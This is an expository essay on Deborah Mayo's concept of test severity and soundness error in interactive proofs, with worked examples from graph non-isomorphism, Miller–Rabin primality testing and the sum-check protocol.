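# Soundness error in interactive proofs as a formal model of test severity

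## Severity and soundness error: the two ideas

Severity, a concept from the philosophy of science and statistics, is the probability that a test would have gone worse for a claim if the claim had been false. Soundness error comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how much work it takes to solve problems. It is an upper bound on the probability that anyone defending a false claim can get a checking procedure to accept it. Both concepts start from the fact that a claim can pass a check without gaining any support from it.

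Suppose a sceptic tests the claim that $2^{67}-1$ is prime by checking whether the number is odd, as every prime above 2 must be. Since $2^{67}$ is even, subtracting 1 leaves an odd number, whether or not that number is prime. The probability of the result "odd" is therefore 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the result gives no reason to believe or doubt the claim. The claim is false, since $2^{67}-1$ equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

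### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory earns credit, which he called "corroboration", only by passing severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it were false. He proposed formal measures of corroboration, but warned that they are misleading unless they reflect how stringently someone has looked for errors in the theory, and he denied that anyone could fully formalise that stringency.

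Deborah Mayo's *Severe Testing* (2025) keeps Popper's word and defines it using the error probabilities of statistics. On this account, data warrant a claim only if the claim agrees with the data and there is a high probability that it would not have passed the test so well if it were false. The oddness check meets the first condition but completely fails the second.

Severity is the probability in the second condition: the probability that the test would have given a result less favourable to the claim than the one observed, if the claim were false. The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book of that name, puts it as a formula:

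$$S = \Pr[\,d(T(\neg H), H) > d(e, H)\,]$$

Here $H$ is the claim, $e$ is the observed evidence, $T(\neg H)$ is the evidence the test would produce if $H$ were false, and $d$ measures how badly a piece of evidence fits $H$. For the oddness check, the misfit is the same in every case, so the inequality never holds and the severity is 0. A related quantity in statistics is the power of a test, which is the probability that the test will reject a hypothesis if the hypothesis is false. Statisticians compute power before any data arrive, but severity depends on the observed result, so two runs of one test can have the same power and give very different severities for the same claim.

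The words "if the claim were false" cover every way the claim could be false, and a severe test has to count against all of them. One white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favours "90% of swans are white" over that hypothesis as strongly as evidence can. But Mayo points out that a single white swan hardly tests the 90% figure. A white swan would still turn up fairly often if 30% or 60% of swans were white. A severe test of the 90% figure would have to count against every other percentage, not only 0%.

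In Mayo's standard worked example, the question is whether the mean temperature of a body of water exceeds 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Someone takes 100 readings at random, and the readings are normally distributed around the true mean with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The average of 100 readings varies less, with a standard error of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ degree. The observed average is 152. If the true mean were 150, about 98 in 100 such averages would be below 152, so the claim that the mean exceeds 150 passes with a severity of about 0.98.

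It is more useful to know how far above 150 the mean lies. Consider the claim that it is above 151. This is false if the true mean is 151 or anything lower, and the test would have been less favourable to it if the average had come out below 152. When the mean is exactly 151, an average of 152 sits one standard error above it, and a normal distribution has 84% of its probability below that point:

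$$\Pr(\bar{X} \le 152;\ \mu = 151) = 0.84$$

If the mean were 150 or 149, an average below 152 would be even more probable. The claim's severity is therefore 0.84, the smallest value over all the ways the claim can be false. For the claim "above 153", the same steps give 0.16, because 152 is one standard error below the borderline case.

| Claim about the mean | Borderline false case | Position of the observed 152 | Severity |
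|---|---|---|---|
| above 150 | 150 | 2 standard errors above | 0.98 |
| above 151 | 151 | 1 standard error above | 0.84 |
| above 152 | 152 | exactly there | 0.50 |
| above 153 | 153 | 1 standard error below | 0.16 |

The readings are the same in every row and only the claim changes. The severity for the opposite claim is one minus the figure shown, so "at most 153" passes with severity 0.84. These figures describe how the test behaves, not the probability that a claim is true. Mayo treats the temperature as a fixed quantity and gives it no probability. The figures also depend on the statistical model (random sampling, a known spread), and Mayo calls such a number only an "indication" of severity until someone has checked those assumptions.

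Many Bayesian statisticians reject severity. They hold that once the data are in, the evidence consists entirely of how probable those data are under each hypothesis. Severity also depends on results that could have occurred but did not, which they consider irrelevant. The dispute matters in practice when a researcher searches through many hypotheses for one that fits. That researcher can end up with the same ratio of probabilities as a colleague who named the hypothesis in advance, and Mayo objects that their tests are not equally good. A Bayesian can answer by giving the searched-out hypothesis a low initial probability. This reply has some merit, but the Bayes factor, the ratio that Bayesian testers usually publish, leaves out that initial probability.

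Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers make a narrower complaint about the water example, that the severity of "above 153" would still be 0.16 if the water were normally at 100 degrees instead of 150. They are right that the normal temperature does not enter the calculation, but it is hard to see why it should. If the mean were 153, an average higher than 152 would turn up 84% of the time, so an average of 152 is poor support for anything above 153, whatever the normal temperature. Mayo adds that an average about 50 standard errors above normal would first cast doubt on the thermometer.

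### Provers and verifiers

The Solovay–Strassen test, described by Babai and Moran (1988), is a far better check of primality than oddness. It makes a random choice and then does a calculation that detects a composite number with a probability of more than one half. A composite number of 300 digits would therefore pass 1,000 independent runs with a probability below $2^{-1000}$, far less than the chance of several hardware failures at once. Because the probability comes from the tester's own random choices, this holds for every composite number, even one that an opponent has picked to be hard to detect, and requires no assumption about where the number came from.

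An interactive proof adds a second party who argues for the claim. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, introduced the idea as a new way to communicate a proof, in which the recipient must ask questions and accepts a very small chance of being wrongly convinced. László Babai independently developed a similar system the same year and named it after King Arthur and Merlin. In it, Arthur recognises Merlin's supernatural intellect but does not trust him.

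Merlin is the prover, who makes the claim and answers the checks. The prover is untrusted and may have unlimited computing power. The verifier runs the checks, then accepts or rejects. It follows the protocol but must run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps it takes may grow no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The verifier's random choices are called its coins.

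Gutoski (2005), in *Short Quantum Games*, sets out the two requirements with separate error terms. For a verifier $V$, a completeness error $c$ and a soundness error $s$, they are:

- **Completeness:** for every true claim $x$ there is a prover $P$ with which $V$ accepts $x$ with probability at least $1-c$.
- **Soundness:** for every false claim $x$ and every prover $P^*$, $V$ accepts $x$ with probability at most $s$.

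Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. A verifier that accepts everything has a completeness error of 0, and one that rejects everything has a soundness error of 0.

The soundness condition is strong mainly because of the order in which the choices are made. The designer first fixes the verifier and the number $s$. An opponent who has read the verifier's program then chooses any false claim and any way of answering the verifier's questions on that claim. The verifier tosses its coins only after that, and the probability is over those tosses alone.

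The soundness condition covers every false claim because an average could hide a serious failure. A verifier that always accepts one particular false claim in a million and rejects the rest would have a tiny average error, but its soundness error is 1, because a dishonest prover will choose that claim. The prover must also fix its strategy before it knows all the verifier's coin flips. Otherwise it could prepare only for the questions it knew were coming, and the bound would no longer apply. In the journal version of their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff draw the practical consequence that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know its program, as long as it can trust the randomness of its own coins.

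Completeness requires only one prover that can defend each true claim. A lazy or incompetent prover may fail to defend a true claim, so a rejection does not by itself show that the claim is false.

Early definitions differed over how small the errors had to be. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff required them to shrink faster than any fixed power of $1/n$ as the length $n$ of the claim grows, whereas Babai and Moran allowed up to a one-in-three chance of a wrong verdict. The choice matters little because the verifier can reduce the error by repeating the protocol.

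### A proof that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, together with lines, called edges, that join some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. To show that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can write down the renaming, and the verifier checks it edge by edge.

Showing that no renaming works is harder. A graph with twenty vertices has more than two billion billion renamings. Some algorithms are much faster than trying them all, and *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) gives one for the general problem that takes $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps on graphs with $n$ vertices. The exponent grows with $n$, though slowly, so this is not polynomial time. Whether a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm exists was an open question in January 2026, according to *Finding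 Graph Isomorphisms in Heated Spaces in Almost No Time* (2026).

Oded Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991), gave an interactive proof for this kind of claim at a time when nobody knew how to write a short conventional one. Both parties hold the two graphs, $G_0$ and $G_1$, and the prover claims that they are not isomorphic. One round goes as follows:

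1. The verifier tosses a fair coin $b$, which comes up 0 or 1, and keeps the result hidden.
2. The verifier takes the graph $G_b$, renames its vertices at random, and sends the prover the resulting graph $H$.
3. The prover replies 0 or 1, according to which of the two graphs it takes $H$ to be a copy of.
4. The verifier accepts if the reply equals $b$.

Suppose first that the claim is true. Let $G_0$ be a path of four vertices in a row and $G_1$ a star, with one central vertex joined to three others. Both have four vertices and three edges. Renaming the vertices doesn't change a graph's shape, so $H$ is either a path or a star, and the prover can tell which by checking for a vertex with three edges. The prover may need a great deal of computing power to tell larger graphs apart, but $H$ is isomorphic to exactly one of the originals, so a prover that can decide isomorphism always answers correctly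 and the completeness error is 0.

Now suppose that the claim is false. Let $G_0$ be the path 1–2–3–4 and $G_1$ the path 2–4–1–3, which is the same shape with other labels. Four labels can form 12 different paths. There are 24 ways to rename four vertices, and each of the 12 paths results from exactly two of them, whichever graph the verifier started from. Say that the prover receives 3–1–2–4. The probability of that graph was 1/12 if the coin showed 0 and 1/12 if it showed 1, so by Bayes' rule

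$$\Pr(b=1 \mid H) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{12}}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{12} + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{12}} = \frac12.$$

The argument works for isomorphic graphs of any size. If some renaming $\varphi$ turns $G_0$ into $G_1$, then applying a random renaming $\pi$ to $G_1$ gives the same graph as applying $\varphi$ and then $\pi$ to $G_0$. A fixed renaming followed by a uniformly random one is again uniformly random, so $H$ has the same distribution for both values of the coin and carries no information about the coin. A prover that always replies 0 or 1 therefore matches the coin with probability exactly 1/2, whatever rule it uses and however long it computes. Goldreich and colleagues note that a prover can do worse by giving some other reply. The soundness error of one round is therefore 1/2. In their full protocol, the verifier sends $m$ such graphs, each with its own coin, and the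 bound falls to $2^{-m}$.

The proof depends on the verifier doing its part properly, not on how hard the prover's task is. Even small lapses by the verifier can let a false claim pass more often. If the coin shows 1 with probability 0.7, a prover with a false claim can reply 1 every time and succeed in 70% of rounds. If the verifier forgets to rename the vertices, the prover can work out the coin's result by comparing the labels of $H$ with those of the two original graphs. If the prover can see the coin, it can answer correctly without looking at $H$.

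Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had already used the same device with numbers. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* gives an example in which the prover claims that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, meaning that no whole number squared leaves the remainder $y$ on division by $x$. The verifier picks a random $z$ that shares no factor with $x$, flips a hidden coin to choose between $z^2$ and $z^2y$, and sends the remainder of the chosen number on division by $x$. Modulo 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4. If $y$ is 3, the verifier sends one of 1, 2 and 4 in the first case and one of 3, 5 and 6 in the second, so the prover can tell which case it is. If $y$ is 2, which is a square, 1, 2 and 4 are equally likely in both cases, so the prover can only guess. The protocol is useful when $x$ is a large number whose factors the verifier does not know, since anyone could check the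 claim directly with a modulus as small as 7.

In Babai's Arthur–Merlin games, the prover sees each coin toss after the verifier makes it, so neither of these protocols would work there unchanged. But Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any kind of claim that can be proved with hidden coins can also be proved with open ones, and Babai and Moran gave an open-coin proof that two graphs are not isomorphic.

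In general, an interactive proof cannot bring the soundness error to zero. Goldreich and colleagues report that if a kind of claim has an interactive proof in which the verifier never accepts a false instance, then it also has short written proofs that a verifier can check without tossing coins. Eliminating the error from the graph protocol would therefore require finding short written proofs that two graphs are not isomorphic.

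## How soundness error bounds severity, and where the two notions differ

When a verifier with a small soundness error accepts a claim, the claim has passed a severe test. We can argue this by treating an interactive proof as an ordinary statistical test. Neither Mayo nor the complexity theorists make this argument, but it requires little beyond their definitions.

### From one bound to the other

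In a statistical test, the tester rejects the null hypothesis if the result disagrees with it strongly enough. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type 1 error. Suppose the null hypothesis is "the claim $x$ is false", and the tester rejects it when the verifier accepts. A type 1 error then means accepting a false claim, and its probability is at most the soundness error $s$.

Suppose the verifier accepts $x$. The only result less favourable to $x$ would have been a rejection. If $x$ were false, the verifier would have rejected it with probability at least $1-s$, whatever the prover did, so the claim has passed with a severity of at least $1-s$. Twenty rounds of the graph protocol have a soundness error of $2^{-20}$, so a claim that passes all twenty has a severity above 0.999999.

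Mayo's water example also relied on a worst case, a mean of exactly 151 degrees, which was easy to find because cooler water always gives lower readings. In an interactive proof, the cases include every false claim and every strategy for defending it, and they have no such order. A soundness proof therefore has to bound the probability that the verifier accepts in all of them.

A high probability of rejecting false claims does not by itself make a test severe. A verifier that ignores the prover and accepts each claim with probability 0.01 has a soundness error of 0.01, so the formula gives every accepted claim a severity of 0.99, even though the verifier accepts true claims no more often than false ones. Mayo's other condition, that the claim must agree with the data, deals with this case. Mayo leaves the measure of agreement open, but a version by Mayo and Aris Spanos requires the data to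 be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. In an interactive proof, completeness plays this role. The verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover with probability at least $1-c$, so acceptance favours the claim as long as $1-c$ is greater than $s$.

### Before the result and after it

Severity depends on the result of a test, but soundness error, like the power of a test, does not. This difference is hardly noticeable in a protocol with only two outcomes, but it becomes clear when the verifier counts successes.

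Take the graph protocol over a bad line that flips 30% of the prover's replies at random. A prover with a true claim now passes each round with probability 0.7. With a false claim the prover still passes with probability at most 1/2, since flipping a guess leaves it a guess. The verifier plays 100 rounds. It cannot insist on 100 passes, so it accepts if there are at least 61. Against a false claim, the probability of that is at most

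$$\sum_{k=61}^{100} \binom{100}{k}\, 2^{-100} \approx 0.018.$$

This is the rule's soundness error. Its completeness error, the chance that a true claim gets 60 passes or fewer, is about 0.021.

Now suppose the prover passes 70 rounds. If the claim is false, the probability of a less favourable result (69 passes or fewer) is at least 0.99996. This probability is the severity, and it is well above the 0.982 that the rule guarantees, even though the rule and its soundness error have not changed.

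| Passes out of 100 | Severity of the claim, at least |
|---|---|
| 61 | 0.982 |
| 65 | 0.998 |
| 70 | 0.99996 |
| 75 | 0.9999997 |

A verifier that reports only "accepted" discards the difference between these rows.

Mayo distinguishes how well a method performs over many uses from how well it has probed a particular claim. In Mayo's view, good performance is necessary for severity but not sufficient. For example, suppose a verifier tosses a fair coin, then runs one round of the ordinary graph protocol on heads and thirty on tails. Over many uses, a false claim passes at most about a quarter of the time, so the soundness error is about 0.25. But a claim that has passed only one round should get a severity of 0.5, not 0.75, because that round would have let a false claim through half the time. A claim that has passed thirty rounds should get more than 0.999999.

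Therefore, if the coins also decide how hard the check will be, the $s$ in the bound should be the soundness error of the check that the verifier actually ran. It is not always obvious which coins to treat as already settled. If the tester treated them all that way, no randomness would remain and the severity could only be 0 or 1.

### Chance in mathematics

The number $2^{67}-1$ is necessarily composite. Even if mathematical claims are true or false by necessity, the Miller–Rabin primality test shows why it is still meaningful to give a probability for what would have happened "if the claim were false".

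Rabin (1980), in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*, turned a condition that Gary Miller had studied into a fast random test. In its usual modern form, it works like this for an odd number $n$:

1. Write $n-1$ as $2^l m$, where $m$ is odd.
2. Pick a number $b$ between 1 and $n-1$ at random.
3. Find the remainder of $b^m$ on division by $n$. If it is 1, then $n$ passes.
4. Otherwise look at the remainders of $b^m, b^{2m}, b^{4m}, \ldots, b^{2^{l-1}m}$. If one of them is $n-1$, then $n$ passes. If none is, $b$ is a "witness" and $n$ is certainly composite.

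A prime has no witnesses, so it always passes. The composite number 2,047 (23 × 89) passes if the tester picks $b=2$, because $2^{1023}$ leaves the remainder 1, but it fails with $b=3$. Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, more than three-quarters of the possible picks are witnesses. A composite number therefore passes $k$ independent picks with probability below $1/4^k$.

As in the Solovay–Strassen test, the only randomness is in the picks. The theorem covers every composite number, so it applies to $n$ if $n$ is composite. We can therefore make sense of "if $n$ were composite" without imagining a world with different arithmetic.

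Someone who ran Rabin's primality test with 50 random picks $2^{100}$ times, even on the same number, should expect no more than one mistake. Rabin called it "nonsensical" to conclude that a number that passes is prime with probability at least $1-2^{-100}$, because a number is either prime or not. In Mayo's terms, the error rate over many runs describes the test's performance, while severity applies the same $2^{-100}$ bound to the one run that took place. Both uses assume that the picks were random, which someone who only reads about the test cannot check.

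Bayesians, who measure degrees of belief with probabilities, have a harder time with mathematical claims. The usual rules of probability require anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including whether $n$ is prime. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, discusses two repairs. Daniel Garber proposed treating mathematical statements as unanalysed units, ignoring the logical links between them. Haim Gaifman proposed giving probabilities only to a limited set of statements, such as those short enough for a person to grasp. Easwaran finds neither fully satisfactory, but argues that some such account must be possible, since mathematicians are uncertain whether particular large numbers are prime, and this uncertainty is not irrational.

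### Severity is not the probability that a claim is true

Rabin's objection does not apply when the number itself is drawn at random. People who generate encryption keys usually find the large primes they need by drawing random odd numbers and testing each one. It then makes sense to ask what share of the numbers that pass are prime, but the soundness error alone does not determine that share.

Near $2^{1024}$, about one number in 710 is prime. Half of all numbers are even, so among odd numbers the share is about one in 355, which means that the odds on a random odd number being prime are 1 to 354. Suppose such a number passes five rounds of Miller–Rabin. Each composite number had a chance of at most 1/1,024 of getting that far, so the severity is above 0.999. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the number is prime are

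$$\frac{\Pr(\text{prime} \mid \text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{composite} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{1}{354} \cdot \frac{1}{\Pr(\text{pass} \mid \text{composite})} \ge \frac{1024}{354} \approx 2.9,$$

which guarantees a probability of only about 74%. The same sum is easier to see with whole numbers. Out of 355,000 random odd numbers, about 1,000 are prime and all of these pass. Of the 354,000 composites, up to 346 could pass as well, which would be about a quarter of all the numbers that passed.

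| Rounds passed | Chance for a composite, at most | Guaranteed probability of being prime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 15% |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 74% |
| 10 | 1/1,048,576 | 99.97% |

About the first four rounds only make up for the scarcity of primes. As Easwaran points out, the number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against the claim. Someone who thought the odds were a trillion to one against a number being prime would reach even odds after it passed 20 rounds.

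Beauchemin, Brassard and colleagues (1988), in *The Generation of Random Numbers That Are Probably Prime*, identified the underlying mistake of treating the probability that a composite number passes as the probability that a number which passes is composite. Philosophers have made it too. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, infers from Rabin's bound that the test is right with probability above $(4^k-1)/4^k$ when it declares a number prime. Hamami compares the test to drawing balls from an urn in which either every ball is white or more than three-quarters are black. The comparison is a good one, but it shows why the inference fails. If only one urn in 355 is all white, drawing five white balls in a row guarantees only the same 74% probability that the urn is all white.

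A claim can also be highly probable without having been tested. Easwaran contrasts primality tests with a lottery that has a million tickets and one winner. The claim "my ticket will lose" has a probability of 0.999999. But the facts that make it so probable, the number of tickets and the fairness of the draw, would be the same if the ticket were the winner, so the claim has passed no test. *Highly probable vs highly probed* (2013), a post on Mayo's blog, is named for this distinction and denies that testers use their results to assign odds to hypotheses.

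In practice, a random number that passes Miller–Rabin is far more likely to be prime than the table suggests. Few composites come near the worst case of 1/4 in Rabin's theorem. Only 880 picks, or about 2%, fail to expose 42,799 (127 × 337), an example from Beauchemin and colleagues. For 79,003 (199 × 397), the figure is 24.8%, but such numbers are rare. Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance (1993), in *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test*, proved that if someone draws random odd numbers of $k$ binary digits until one passes a single round, the result is composite with probability at most $k^2\,4^{2-\sqrt{k}}$. For $k = 1{,}024$ this is $2^{-40}$, less than one in a trillion, whereas the worst-case bound allows a probability of almost 99%.

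The popular belief that a random number which passes $k$ rounds is composite with probability at most $4^{-k}$ is correct, but not for the reason usually given. *Further investigations with the strong probable prime test* completed the proof for numbers of every size. If every composite passed each round with probability 1/4, the bound would be too low by a factor of about 354 for numbers of 1,024 binary digits.

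An average of this kind does not help when someone else chooses the number. The number 79,003 has the form $(12m+7)(24m+13)$ with both factors prime, and Beauchemin and colleagues note that every number of that form is about equally hard to expose, so an opponent can look for a large one. The tester can then rely only on the worst-case bound, not on the average or the prior odds of 1 to 354. Another common primality test, the strong Lucas test, had only worst-case bounds until *Average Case Error Estimates of the Strong Lucas Test* (2023) supplied the first average-case results.

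Even for a single number, a tester can usually use only the worst-case bound. The claim that 42,799 is prime would pass one round with a severity of about 0.98, well above the guaranteed 0.75. But Louis Monier's formula for the exact share of witnesses depends on the number's factors, and a tester who knows those factors doesn't need the test.

### The Bayesian objection

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, who criticize Mayo's water example in *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (2022), accept that severity matters, though many Bayesians reject it. They locate it in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. A good design should make strong evidence probable and limit the probability of misleading evidence, and this second aim is very close to requiring a small soundness error. After the experiment, though, they look only at the Bayes factor, the probability of the observed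 data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

*A Bayesian perspective on severity* also calls for hypotheses that make specific predictions. One worked example imagines two treatments for post-traumatic stress. A vague hypothesis puts the success rate of one below 50% and that of the other above 50%. A specific hypothesis puts them at 20–30% and 70–80%. When the results fit both hypotheses, the specific one gets more support from four patients per treatment (a Bayes factor of 4.37) than the vague one gets from twenty (3.89). Mayo's definition of severity has no separate requirement for specificity, and she replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test that could find it wrong.

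The noisy graph protocol shows what is at stake. Suppose the prover passes exactly 61 rounds, the lowest score that the verifier accepts. The severity is 0.98, which sounds impressive. But 61 passes are only 1.8 times as probable with a true claim as with a false one whose prover passes half the time:

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.5}\right)^{61} \left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right)^{39} \approx 1.8$$

On the scale that van Dongen and colleagues use, a factor between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" evidence. With 70 passes the factor is about 3,700, and both sides would call the evidence strong. They disagree at 61 passes because severity is based on comparing that score with all lower scores, and doesn't account for the fact that a true claim would usually have scored higher.

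This complaint is reasonable, but the Bayes factor also has a weakness, because it depends on how well an honest prover would do. If the line flipped 40% of replies instead of 30%, the same 61 passes would favour the claim by about 11 to 1. The severity would still be 0.98, because it depends only on what a prover can achieve with a false claim, which is what a proof of soundness establishes.

*Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), an early reply from Mayo, objects that a claim should not count as severely tested just because it fits the data better than some chosen rival, a problem the white swan example illustrated. The problem is sharper in interactive proofs because a dishonest prover can choose to pass fewer than half the rounds. A Bayesian who wants a single probability for "61 passes if the claim is false" must therefore decide how probable each strategy is. Someone who considers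 every pass rate from 0 to 1/2 equally probable would get a Bayes factor of about 47 from those 61 passes, or "very strong" evidence. That would overstate the evidence if a dishonest prover's pass rate were 1/2. Soundness error needs no assumption about how probable each strategy is because it is calculated for the worst-case prover.

Van Dongen and colleagues reinterpret severity as requiring both a high Bayes factor for the claim and a low probability of misleading evidence for it if its competitor is true. But they also hold that the severity of the test does not affect the assessment of the evidence. Mayo's main reply is that these positions are inconsistent, because the second requirement then has no effect once the data have been collected. Mayo proposes that Bayesians report severity alongside the Bayes factor.

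This disagreement matters in practice when the tester can decide when to stop. Suppose a verifier keeps adding rounds until the number of passes is three standard errors above half the rounds. A prover with a false claim who passes each round with probability 1/2 will eventually reach that threshold with probability 1, so the severity of the result is 0. But anyone who sets the alternative hypothesis to the pass rate that best fits the final score will report a Bayes factor of about 90.

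A Bayesian who fixes the alternative in advance is much better protected. In the noisy protocol, which compares a pass rate of 0.7 with one of 0.5, each pass multiplies the Bayes factor by 1.4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.6. If the claim is false, a pass is no more likely than a failure, so the factor does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never falls below 0 and does not grow on average has at most a 1/100 chance of ever reaching 100. Mayo acknowledges a bound of this kind, but only when the tester names two exact hypotheses beforehand and one of them must be true. Soundness extends the bound to every dishonest prover here, because none can pass more than half the rounds on average. A verifier that accepts once this Bayes factor reaches 100 therefore has a soundness error of at most 0.01, however many rounds it runs.

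## How a random check can expose any false claim

An interactive proof can have a small soundness error only if every false claim forces the prover into mistakes that the verifier is likely to find. An ordinary argument for a false claim may contain only one mistake. If exactly one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, someone who reads one step at random finds the mistake with probability 1/1,000. This spot check has a soundness error of 0.999, so an argument that passes it has passed a test with a severity of only 0.001.

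Extra spot checks reduce the chance of missing the mistake only slowly. After $k$ random draws, the mistake is still hidden with probability $0.999^k$, which first falls below 1% at 4,603 draws, more than four times the work of reading the whole argument. Even a reader who never draws the same step twice has to read 990 of the 1,000 steps to be 99% sure of finding the mistake. *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010), a set of lecture notes, describes the worst case, in which a proposed solution satisfies every condition on a list except the last one the verifier checks.

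The verifier can avoid this problem by making the prover use polynomials to present the claim in another form, in which a single mistake shows up almost everywhere the verifier might look.

### The sum-check protocol

A polynomial is an expression built by adding and multiplying variables and numbers, such as $xy + x$. Its degree in a variable is the highest power of that variable, which is 1 for both $x$ and $y$ here. Two different straight lines cross at most once. More generally, two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most $d$, agree at no more than $d$ points. This is because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most $d$, which has at most $d$ roots.

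Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan used this fact in the sum-check protocol of 1990. The prover claims to know the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs in which every variable is 0 or 1. With $m$ variables there are $2^m$ such inputs, usually far too many for the verifier to add up. The arithmetic uses a finite field, a finite set of numbers that can be added, subtracted, multiplied and divided. The field with 101 elements consists of the numbers 0 to 100, and every result is replaced by its remainder on division by 101.

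Take $g(x,y) = xy + x$ over this field. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the true sum is 3. A dishonest prover claims that it is 4. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_1(X)$, which should be $g$ summed over $y$ only. The honest answer is $g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 2X = 3X$.
2. The verifier checks that $s_1$ has degree at most 1 and that $s_1(0) + s_1(1)$ equals the claimed sum.
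3. The verifier picks a random field element $r_1$ and sends it to the prover. The prover must now defend the claim that $g(r_1,0) + g(r_1,1)$ equals $s_1(r_1)$.
4. The prover sends a second polynomial $s_2(Y)$, which should be $g(r_1,Y)$. The verifier checks that it has degree at most 1 and that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = s_1(r_1)$.
5. The verifier picks a random $r_2$, works out $g(r_1,r_2)$ itself, and accepts if the result equals $s_2(r_2)$.

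The dishonest prover cannot send the true polynomial, $3X$, first, because $0 + 3$ is not 4. It can send $2X + 1$, which passes because $1 + 3 = 4$. If the verifier then picks $r_1 = 5$, the false polynomial gives 11 but the true one gives 15, so the prover has to defend another false claim, about a sum of only two terms. The honest second polynomial, $5Y + 5$, would fail because $5 + 10$ is 15, not 11. The prover can send $Y + 5$ instead, since $5 + 6 = 11$. If the verifier now picks $r_2 = 7$, the prover's polynomial gives 12, but $g(5,7)$ is 40, so the verifier rejects.

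The prover needs a lucky pick to escape. The polynomials $2X + 1$ and $3X$ agree only at $X = 1$. If the verifier picks $r_1 = 1$, both give 3, the remaining claim is true, and the prover can answer honestly from then on. This happens with probability 1/101. Otherwise the prover gets one more chance of at most 1/101 in the second round. The soundness error is therefore at most 2/101, or about 2%. The best cheating strategy comes very close to that bound, succeeding with probability

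$$\frac{1}{101} + \frac{100}{101} \cdot \frac{1}{101} = \frac{201}{10{,}201}.$$

The same reasoning works for $m$ variables, a degree of at most $d$ in each, and a field $F$ with $|F|$ elements. As long as the current claim is false, the honest polynomial would fail the verifier's addition check, so the prover must send a different one. A random point hides the difference with probability at most $d/|F|$. Adding up this chance over $m$ rounds gives

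$$\text{soundness error} \le \frac{m\,d}{|F|}.$$

If no pick is lucky for the prover, the last claim is still false, and the verifier detects this by evaluating $g$ itself. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of cryptography lecture notes, shows why the verifier cannot skip that evaluation. In its example, over a field of seven elements, a prover sends a false polynomial that passes the addition check and fails only at the final evaluation. Seven elements would be too few in practice, since the bound on the soundness error for two variables is 2/7. Designers can make this bound as small as they like by choosing a larger field.

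The degree check matters just as much, because without it the prover could send a polynomial of degree 100 that equals $3X$ everywhere except at 0, where its value is 1. The addition check would pass, because $1 + 3 = 4$, and a random pick would miss the one false value 100 times in 101.

The protocol also fails if the prover can predict the verifier's random numbers. A prover who knew in advance that $r_1$ would be 5 could send $59X + 23$. This polynomial gives 23 at 0 and 82 at 1, which add up to 105, or 4 modulo 101. At 5 it gives 318, which is 15 modulo 101, the true value. The verifier must therefore draw each random number after the prover has committed to a polynomial.

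With two variables, the verifier doesn't need the protocol because it can add the four numbers itself. With 300 variables there are $2^{300}$ terms, but the verifier still needs only 300 short messages and one evaluation of the polynomial. The prover generally does most of the computation, and its running time can grow with the number of terms.

### Which claims have interactive proofs

Many claims that are not about polynomials can be rewritten as claims about sums. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, "not $a$" becomes $1-a$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $1-(1-a)(1-b)$. The sum of the resulting polynomial over all 0/1 inputs is the number of ways to make a logical formula true, provided the field is large enough that different counts do not leave the same remainder. A prover can therefore use sum-check to show that a formula has no solutions, by proving that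 the sum is 0. Nobody knows how to write short conventional proofs for all claims of this kind.

Adi Shamir extended the method to prove that the problem classes IP and PSPACE are equal, which is one of the best-known results in complexity theory. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier and errors of at most 1/3. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long the computation takes.

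This makes a very wide range of claims checkable, such as the claim that the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A conventional proof might have to list a reply to every possible line of play, which would be far too long to read. An interactive proof lets a slow verifier check the claim in a conversation of manageable length. The verifier can also check the claim that the first player cannot force a win, because a computer that can answer a question within the memory limit can also answer its negation.

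The theorem also limits interactive proofs of this kind to problems in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier by going through all possible conversations one at a time. These proofs apply only to claims stated in exact formal terms, which may not capture what someone wanted to know.

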